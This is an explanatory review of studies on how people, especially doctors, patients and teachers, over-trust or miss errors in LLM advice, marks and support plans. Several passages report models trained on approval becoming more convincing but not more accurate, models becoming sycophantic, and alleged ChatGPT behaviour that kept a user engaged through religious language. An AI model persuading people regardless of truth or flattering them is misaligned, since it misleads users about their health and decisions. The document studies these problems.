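In Palod and colleagues' study, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong ones by about 4, while the model's reasoning text did not raise acceptance of wrong answers. These results support a milder claim than their conclusion that explanations create false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. Each condition had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers. Differences of less than about 14 points, including the apparent benefit of arguments on both sides,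 could easily be due to chance.

More worryingly, when participants said the reasoning text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer correct 87% of the time, but their judgements were right only 56% of the time.

### Why training can reward convincing answers

The way developers train LLMs may make this problem worse. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which replies people will prefer, then adjust the LLM to score well on those predictions. This training favours true replies if people can tell which are true, but it also favours long, confident or tidily argued replies if people approve of those qualities.

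Palod and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what a model would gain if a developer trained it on their participants' approval. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one, each with an argument in its favour, would raise approval from 58% to 74%. Adding such an argument to a right answer would raise it from 60% to 74%. On these numbers, learning to argue would raise approval almost as much as learning to be right, and it may be much easier on hard problems. Even arguing for wrong answers would raise approval a little.

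In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then asked people to check the models' answers within a few minutes. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. After the training, people approved incorrect answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems.

Palod and colleagues suspect that training models for user approval also explains why one-sided arguments persuaded their participants. They cite research in which models trained to please users became less accurate and more likely to agree with the user. Their own experiment cannot confirm this cause because they did not compare models before and after such training. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems that software can check, which rewards correct answers directly, but no similar check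 exists for most advice on a patient's treatment or an employee's promotion.

People who see only the argument may be unable to check whether it is true. In the first of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the LLM argued for false answers as successfully as for true ones. On the last question, it won people over 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be chance. These conversations raised people's average confidence from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. However, the researchers had chosen final questions on which people were unsure. In a later experiment, conversation with the LLM persuaded people much more than simply being told its answer.

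### What the persuasion experiments add

Research on political persuasion offers another way to separate the effect of how much an AI writes from the effect of how well it writes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change others' opinions on British policy issues in typed conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

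In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. If AI's phrasing were unusually persuasive in itself, AI should have kept some advantage. The researchers attribute most of the effect to the quantity of information, but they restricted length and speed together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

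These conversations differ from ordinary advice because the AI had instructions to persuade and the issues had no agreed right answer. The researchers also measured changes of opinion rather than mistakes. The results show that a chatbot can change people's opinions when instructed to, but not how often ordinary advice misleads them.

For a chatbot to change people's views on a subject, they also have to be discussing it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, its replies included covert arguments against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question,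 the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the 1-point shift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The researchers emphasise that 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never encountered the subject, but that explains only part of the gap. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average effect was only 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot also raised the subject only in passing, at most once per session.

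The small effect of covert persuasion offers little reassurance about advice, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to see a doctor has already chosen the subject and wants an answer. In a side experiment closer to that situation, researchers in the same study paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. Those who received the favourable view became more positive by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

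## Whether doctors and patients catch wrong advice

Doctors should be harder to mislead than people answering questions about films, because they know the subject and can check the advice against the patient. Patients usually have only the reply to go on. Researchers have tested both groups, mostly with advice the researchers knew was wrong.

### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran the most direct test on doctors, a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in 2026. An earlier version, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the design. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their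 usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

Physicians who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

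The 14-point gap understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the flawed group received wrong advice on only three of its six vignettes. If sound advice worked equally well in both groups, the whole gap came from those three, where it was about 28 points. Physicians in the flawed group would then have scored roughly 62% on them, so many either didn't read the advice or noticed that something was wrong.

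No group worked without AI, which makes it hard to say how much of the gap was harm. Suppose the physicians would have scored 75% alone. Right advice then added about 10 points and wrong advice took away about 13. If they would have scored only 62% alone, wrong advice did no damage, and the flawed group merely missed out on some help. The first case seems more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study in which wrong recommendations pushed healthcare professionals' accuracy below their baseline. The trial also had no untrained physicians, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem but not whether the training reduced it. (A follow-up trial has since tested warnings.)

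Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from a colleague also misleads doctors. This is a fair criticism of the term "automation bias", since no physician in the trial received the same mistakes from a person. It matters less to a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors, because the hospital needs to know how many errors they miss, whether or not a colleague would have misled them equally. How AI and colleagues compare in practice also depends on how often each is wrong and how often doctors consult them, and a doctor can consult a chatbot about every patient.

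### Labels that patients' outcomes contradicted

Doctors eventually see how some of their patients fare, which ought to expose a faulty system. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Viñas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with a total of 223 physicians in experiments about a fictitious disease.

Each physician saw 60 invented patients. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. For each one, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient.

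| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating, both types | 50 | 0 |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions helped make the false labels look true. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A doctor who remembered the recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would have thought the AI was right. The physicians also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average, too few to show how many such patients recover without treatment.

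That cannot explain the second experiment, where every type of patient recovered equally often. There, physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug higher. Viñas and her co-authors point out that frequent treatment followed by frequent recovery often persuades people that a useless remedy works.

In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference to how often they gave the drug. It may not have mattered that the labels came from an AI either, since an earlier version with lay people had similar results even though the researchers had not presented the labels as the work of an AI. This fits Zwaan and colleagues' objection.

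The doctors also lacked most of the information they normally use. The patients had no history, the disease was unfamiliar, and the physicians knew nothing about how the AI had reached its labels. Viñas and colleagues add that most doctors learn to work within established classifications and to challenge them only with a strong reason. The experiments are good evidence that doctors struggle to detect a bad label from outcomes alone, which is a hard statistical task for anyone, but weaker evidence that doctors would ignore contrary signs in a patient they could examine.

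### Pathologists, radiologists and students

The losses were much smaller among pathologists. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but inaccurate advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7%. An older review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

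Even this may be slightly too high, because someone who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will not give exactly the same estimate. Some correct estimates would therefore have become incorrect without any advice. A second round without AI would have shown how many.

A time limit on half of the images did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's estimate influenced the expert's final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier one did. General practitioners estimating cancer risk in another experiment behaved similarly. On average, they moved about 54% of the way towards the advice, whereas people typically move only about 30%.

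Radiologists often failed to catch wrong advice in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to put 50 mammograms into standard categories, and gave them suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

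These figures are not directly comparable with the pathologists' 7%, because the pathology study counted only correct answers that wrong advice overturned. The mammogram study counted every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion, including some the radiologists would have made anyway. But very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms right when the suggestions were right, so their 37-point drop with wrong ones is unlikely to come mainly from mammograms they would have misread on their own.

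Students are in a worse position than either group to catch wrong advice because they have less knowledge to check it against. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year medical students to rank the possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot, and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The chatbot therefore helped on balance, particularly students whose first answers were weak.

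The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those whose accuracy fell and those whose accuracy rose reported more influence than those whose accuracy did not change. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their minds but not whether their answers had improved, even though all of them had just attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do.

### Draft replies to patients

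Many American hospitals now use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages. The doctor sees a complete draft before writing anything, and any error she misses reaches the patient.

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). All but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error in it (Medical Economics, *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*). Epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

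In real clinics, staff don't use most of the replies to patients that AI drafts for them. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* and found that staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts where hospitals had installed such a tool. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system and found that they used 19.4%.

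When doctors use few AI drafts, fewer bad ones reach patients, but this doesn't show that doctors catch the errors in the drafts they choose. A doctor may reject one draft for its gushing tone and miss a wrong dose in the next. How doctors edit the drafts they keep is better evidence of scrutiny. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. In another, physicians spent longer reading when they had drafts and replied no faster. In examples from that study, they kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

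Doctors have good reason to rewrite the replies that AI drafts for their patients. When researchers gave GPT-4 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of its drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models have problems too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and tested drafts by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. One of the researchers, Sarah Preum, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". The drafts often missed the clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

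Results may differ between the simulation and the clinics because the doctors didn't know the simulated patients. A doctor who has treated someone for years may notice immediately that a draft ignores the patient's kidney disease. But among these studies, only the simulation's researchers knew where the errors were, so nobody has a comparable count of what doctors miss in real replies.

### What current systems get wrong

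How much these lapses matter depends on how often the advice is wrong and in what way. For questions that doctors ask, the best current figures come from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from 2026. The researchers took 100 real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists and rewrote them to protect patients' privacy. Specialists and other physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for benefit and harm.

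The researchers tested 45 LLMs and concentrated on 20 recent ones, along with four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The LLMs included general models from OpenAI (including GPT-5.4), Anthropic and Google, and specialist medical models such as Google's MedGemma. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools did best. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

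In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system failed to recommend something important. Similarly, the chatbot's reply about the woman with chest pain does not suggest a scan or mention her pill or her flight. A doctor who checks such a reply sentence by sentence may find little to correct. To notice what is missing, the doctor has to work out independently what a complete answer would contain.

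These rates probably overstate the danger to patients. The grading software often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it, and many omissions involved counselling or follow-up that a doctor might arrange anyway. The rates also measure potential rather than actual harm. But the researchers counted an error as severe only if all three raters independently called it severe.

Wu and colleagues also ran a trial with 101 US physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans. But the physicians often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4, and their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's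 advice.

In that trial, the more visible problem was under-reliance. This doesn't contradict Qazi and colleagues' result, since a doctor can accept a chatbot's wrong diagnosis and ignore its sensible suggestion about follow-up in the same case. The two trials also involved different kinds of error. Accepting every suggestion does little harm when a system mostly errs by leaving things out, because few of its suggestions are harmful, but when researchers have planted wrong diagnoses, a doctor who accepts everything accepts those too.

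### Patients and their conversations with chatbots

LLMs have also made errors when answering patients' questions. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. Those models are now old. Lay people may not notice such answers. In a 2025 study by Shekar and colleagues, people who rated medical answers trusted an LLM's inaccurate answers about as much as doctors' answers. The participants did not have to act on the answers they rated.

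*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a larger study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026, measured what people conclude after a conversation with an LLM. It gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios describing symptoms, such as a sudden, severe headache during an evening out. Participants had to list the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

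Given the full scenario, the LLMs named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than they did. The LLMs alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for people, with or without an LLM.

Over-trust cannot account for most of this gap, because people who simply copied a good adviser would have done much better. In the transcripts, the LLMs named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, so roughly 26 percentage points of the gap arose before participants had a right answer to accept or reject. At least another 34 points arose between the LLMs' replies and the participants' final answers.

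Much of the first loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message left out facts the LLM needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The physician Naheed Ali described the same problem to Tanatarova, saying that someone who asks which supplements help with tiredness will probably get a neat list of supplements, and may get no hint that the cause could be a thyroid problem or depression. A doctor would ask further questions to get the missing facts.

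LLMs also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known that a slight change in wording would reverse the advice.

The second loss occurred when participants chose among the LLMs' suggestions. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. Participants rejected many correct suggestions (under-reliance) and accepted many wrong ones (over-reliance). A few seemed to defer to the LLM's tone, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

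Emanuel and Baker-Butler's complaint that participants were describing someone else's symptoms applies to this Oxford study, which Wachter cited against them. People with a real headache might describe it more fully. They might also be frightened, which the study did not try to reproduce. The study ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking questions. Bean and colleagues found that tests with simulated patients would not settle this. When LLMs played the patients, they identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

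### The lawsuits

In 2026, several patients or their families sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Their complaints give only the plaintiffs' account, which the courts have not yet tested.

Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) reports allegations by Scott Winters, a Florida man who nearly died from a blood clot. He says that in 2025 he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, about recurrent dizzy spells, and that it advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about a tender groin, it allegedly replied that this was probably not dangerous. He went into hospital the next day. According to the complaint, his doctors said his lack of movement had probably brought on the clot.

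Winters, a former pastor, also alleges that ChatGPT at first told him to consult a professional but later stopped, and that it adopted the language of Christian ministry to keep him talking. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) adds that he accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor or a substitute for medical care, and that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. The company retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

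The parents of Bowen Wan, the Seattle woman with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The schedule allegedly reduced her dose from 400 milligrams a day to zero (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). In an earlier case, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose, say that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement (ABA Journal, *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death*).

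Even if every allegation is true, a handful of cases cannot show how often patients follow dangerous advice, given how many people ask chatbots about their health. It is also unclear what each person would have done without ChatGPT, so these may not be cases of over-reliance in the narrow sense. But Winters describes months of conversation with a system that had details of his diagnoses and his faith, which the experiments did not test. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study worked through at most two invented cases, so the study provides little evidence of how much trust such a relationship creates.

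### Why doctors resisted some wrong advice

Doctors resisted wrong advice far more in some studies than in others. The table includes the two experiments on explanations, by Xu and colleagues and by Spitzer and colleagues.

| Study | Participants | Form of advice | What they could check it against | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | Prose | Vignette and usual resources | Scores 14 points lower, with errors in half of the vignettes |
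| Viñas and colleagues | 223 physicians | Label | Recoveries of 60 patients | Drug rated 19 to 20 points higher for "highly sensitive" patients |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Category | Mammogram | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 28 pathology experts | Number | Tissue image | About 7% rate of overturned correct estimates |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Prose or bare diagnosis | Case description and scan | Followed about 30% of the time, or 63% to 80% with a list |
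| Xu and colleagues | 153 primary care doctors | Label, images or prose | Photograph | Accuracy barely changed |

Some of this variation comes from the measurements, since Xu and colleagues' doctors had few right answers for wrong advice to spoil.

Knowledge of the subject better explains who catches wrong advice. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study lost far less accuracy after wrong suggestions than the least experienced, and more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the gain. The physicians in Viñas and colleagues' study had years of practice, but it could not help them because the disease was invented. Expertise seems to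 protect doctors only on the cases it covers, and only partly, since very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong after a wrong suggestion.

Doctors also need something to check the advice against, and checking has to be reasonably easy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to AI as its output became harder to verify. The physicians in the fictitious-disease study had all the evidence they needed to check the advice, but they would have had to keep separate tallies of treated and untreated patients in their heads.

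Doctors' expectations of the system probably also affect whether they catch its errors. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately began with ten correct suggestions. In the message simulation, 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, so a physician who had approved several good ones had little reason to suspect the next. This explanation fits Jones and colleagues' finding that lay people trusted an AI more after a perfect record, but none of the studies of doctors varied the system's record to test it.

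Across these studies, doctors were not consistently more likely to follow wrong advice when it was fluently worded. Two of the largest effects came from advice with no prose, one from a category and the other from a label, while radiologists who read a full page of reasoning followed wrong advice less than a third of the time. Polished prose may still make a particular doctor more likely to accept wrong advice on a particular case. But a hospital should not expect its doctors to start catching the errors if it removes the prose and shows only the diagnosis.

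Evidence from real consultations is thin. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared doctors' notes from specialist consultations with and without a chatbot's assistance and found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The finding is encouraging, but it does not distinguish doctors who read the assessments carefully and disagreed from doctors who never read them, or from doctors who accepted every word because the chatbot usually reached the conclusions they would have reached anyway.

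## Marks, support plans and admissions in education

A teacher who accepts a wrong mark for an essay will probably never find out, because no later event shows what the essay deserved, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may learn of it when the patient comes back. Teachers therefore depend even more than doctors on noticing a mistake at the time, but researchers have studied their ability to do so much less.

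A teacher can upload an essay and a marking scheme to an LLM and get back a proposed mark with a paragraph justifying it. To draft a support plan, the teacher can type a few phrases about the pupil into a form, and the LLM will suggest goals and teaching strategies. An admissions officer can ask for a summary of an application instead of reading all of it, and a student can ask a chatbot which courses to take.

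### Correcting a wrong mark

The best evidence on marking comes from Greece. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers one student exercise each, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and a list stated whether each was right or wrong. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8, and the others saw one, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that the 5 came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. The table shows the average gap between the teachers' own marks and the fair mark.

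| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Gap if a "colleague" suggested it | Gap if an "AI" suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected a suggested mark less when it was too harsh and they thought it came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 marks (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50). The label made no significant difference when the suggested mark was too lenient.

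The suggestion was three marks away from the fair mark, so in the harsh case, gaps of 1.39 and 1.59 are 46% and 53% of the distance to the suggestion. The suggestion's true effect was probably smaller, because some teachers would have given less than 8 anyway, for example if they thought the one wrong answer was a serious mistake. Nobody marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many teachers would have done this.

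Most of the gap also appeared when the mark supposedly came from a colleague, which supports Zwaan and colleagues' point about doctors, that people mislead each other too. But if a school starts using AI to propose marks, its teachers may previously have marked without any suggestion. In that case, the full effect of the suggestion matters, not just the part due to the AI label.

An explicit list of right and wrong answers did little to stop teachers from following the AI's harsh mark, and those with more years in the job were no better at resisting it. The label had a clear effect among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, and no clear effect among the others, though the differences between these groups are uncertain. Teachers were influenced even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI mark at all.

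Goulas and colleagues think teachers left the harsh mark alone because it made the AI seem competent. This explanation is doubtful because the teachers rated the marker's ability only after giving their own marks, and the researchers also report that teachers rated human markers as more able in both cases.

There is much less evidence in education than in medicine, where several trials have given doctors an LLM's written reasoning, including reasoning the researchers knew was wrong. The Greek teachers saw only a number and a label. A registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, would fill both gaps by having teachers mark short pieces of student work with no AI input, with an AI's suggested mark, or with the mark and a one-sentence rationale. Another, *Teacher Biases and AI*, tests whether access to AI narrows or widens the differences between the marks teachers give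 to the same script under different student names. So far, both trials have plans but no findings.

### How reliable the suggested marks are

A strong pull towards the AI's mark can do harm when that mark is wrong, and AI marks for essays often differ a lot from human ones. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. They usually gave higher marks than people had, and in one case the AI and human marks were 40 points apart on a scale of 100.

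*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) concludes that AI can assist markers but should not replace them for students near a grade boundary, where two marks are enough to change the grade. In the study, an AI agent marked handwritten university exams out of 20, using three files of marking criteria. Its marks still differed from the human ones by about two-thirds of a mark on average.

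A school can't easily judge the accuracy of its own AI marking system from tests done elsewhere. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that how closely AI marks matched human marks depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) adds that an LLM's marks depend on what it has already marked in the same conversation, and recommends a new session for each student. If a teacher pastes thirty essays into one conversation, the last may therefore get a different mark than it would have if marked first.

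*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) suggests that schools could not find doubtful essay marks by getting several AI marks for each essay and checking only the essays on which they disagree. In physics exams, AI marks that disagreed more also tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.40. The correlation for essays was −0.28, so disagreement did not help to find the errors.

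Teachers could catch some errors easily by reading the work. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's short answers. One question asked for a character trait of a girl in a story. Models often gave credit for answers such as "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a passing feeling or an action. Human markers agreed almost perfectly on this question (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but GPT-4's agreement with them was only 0.50. Newer models may do better. The example still shows why a marker needs to read the answer, since a justification that calls "helping" a trait sounds reasonable until the marker checks the question.

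### One essay and two markers

Universities and exam boards often have two people mark important work because they are unlikely to make exactly the same mistakes. Using an LLM can remove this protection even when everyone follows the rules.

Suppose a history essay deserves 58 and the boundary for the higher grade is 60. An LLM proposes 62 and praises the student's "sustained engagement with competing interpretations", although the student has named four historians without comparing their arguments. The first marker had been thinking of 58, but the LLM's comment is well written and the essay does mention the historians, so she gives 61. The second marker reads the same comment, finds the historians in the essay and also gives 61. The university's records show that two experienced markers agreed, although both had read the LLM's comment before giving their marks.

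Suppose two markers, working alone, grade the same 100 essays, all of which deserve the lower grade. Each marker wrongly gives the higher grade to 20 of them. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 20% of those 20, or 4 essays.

Now suppose both markers see an LLM's rationale, and the LLM is as accurate as they are, so it wrongly argues for the higher grade on 20 essays. Each marker accepts a wrong rationale 70% of the time, and gives the wrong grade 5% of the time when the rationale is right. The last row of the table assumes that a third marker, working alone and as accurate as the other two were alone, settles any disagreements.

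| Out of 100 essays | Markers work alone | Both see the same rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grades from each marker | 20 | 18 |
| Both markers wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Markers agree | 68 | 84 |
| Wrong final grades | 10 | 13 |

Each marker becomes slightly more accurate with the LLM, but the pair becomes less accurate because they now make their remaining mistakes on the same essays. Agreement between markers rises from 68% to 84%, so a university that judged its marking by agreement would think it had improved. It would also send half as many essays to a third marker.

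The invented figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since two people working alone also tend to misjudge the same difficult essays. An easy remedy is to show the rationale only to the first marker. Both markers are then wrong on about 4 essays again, and the first marker still benefits from the LLM's help.

### Support and behaviour plans

Schools in the United States must write a legally binding Individualized Education Program (IEP) for each child who receives special education. In July 2024, Hardy tested the IEP tool in Khanmigo, an AI assistant from the education charity Khan Academy. He described a child in a third-grade maths class who was struggling but good at sports, and changed only whether the child was Black, Hispanic or White. He added spaces to the text to vary the plans without changing the meaning of the request. The table shows how often some recommendations appeared in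 the resulting 69 plans.

| Recommendation | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23 plans) | White (21 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Timers to keep the child on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Rewards for good behaviour | 100% | 100% | 100% |

White children were much more likely to get extra teaching, and Black children were more likely to get measures to control their behaviour. A teacher could not notice this from a single plan. A Black child's plan without small-group teaching would not stand out, since 19% of the White children's plans also left it out. If she compared one White child's plan with one Black child's, she would find small-group teaching in only the White child's plan about 58% of the time (0.81 × 0.72). Even then, she could reasonably attribute the difference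 to the children's needs.

She would be more likely to notice another mistake. More than half of the plans for each group recommended training for school staff, which does not belong in a child's IEP. Someone who knows what an IEP should contain can see that in one reading.

Hardy's test was artificial because he typed the child's race into a box meant for a disability, which few teachers would do. He acknowledges that he deliberately used poor input. He also compared many recommendations without correcting for the number of comparisons, although the difference in small-group teaching is too large to dismiss as chance for that reason. The results show that the tool could produce unequal plans, but they don't show how often teachers received them.

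Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families and schools, used names to signal students' race instead of stating it. It assessed four AI teacher assistants: Khanmigo, MagicSchool, Curipod and Google's Gemini in Classroom. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes how Common Sense Media's researchers tested MagicSchool and Gemini for bias. They requested a behaviour plan for a student who struggled with reading and acted aggressively. They ran the same prompt 100 times, using names that Americans associate with White people in 50 runs and with Black people in the other 50. Each set was half male and half female.

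Gemini's plan for "Annie" recommended calm responses that would avoid escalation. Its plan for "Lakeesha" recommended "immediate" responses, and its plan for "Kareem" did not mention praise or how to respond to aggression. Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's work on AI, told Chalkbeat that the problem was visible only across a large sample.

Repeating one prompt with different names is a sound way to look for bias, because nothing else about the student changes. But the test covered only one kind of student, and Chalkbeat gives examples rather than counts, so the size of the difference is unclear. Someone also has to decide whether "immediate" is harsher than "non-escalating", and knowing the student's name could influence that decision. Google and MagicSchool said they could not reproduce the result, although Google turned off its shortcut for behaviour strategies while it tested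 further. MagicSchool added that it tells teachers not to enter students' names. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use these tools for IEPs or behaviour plans, and warns that new teachers may lack the experience to judge the output.

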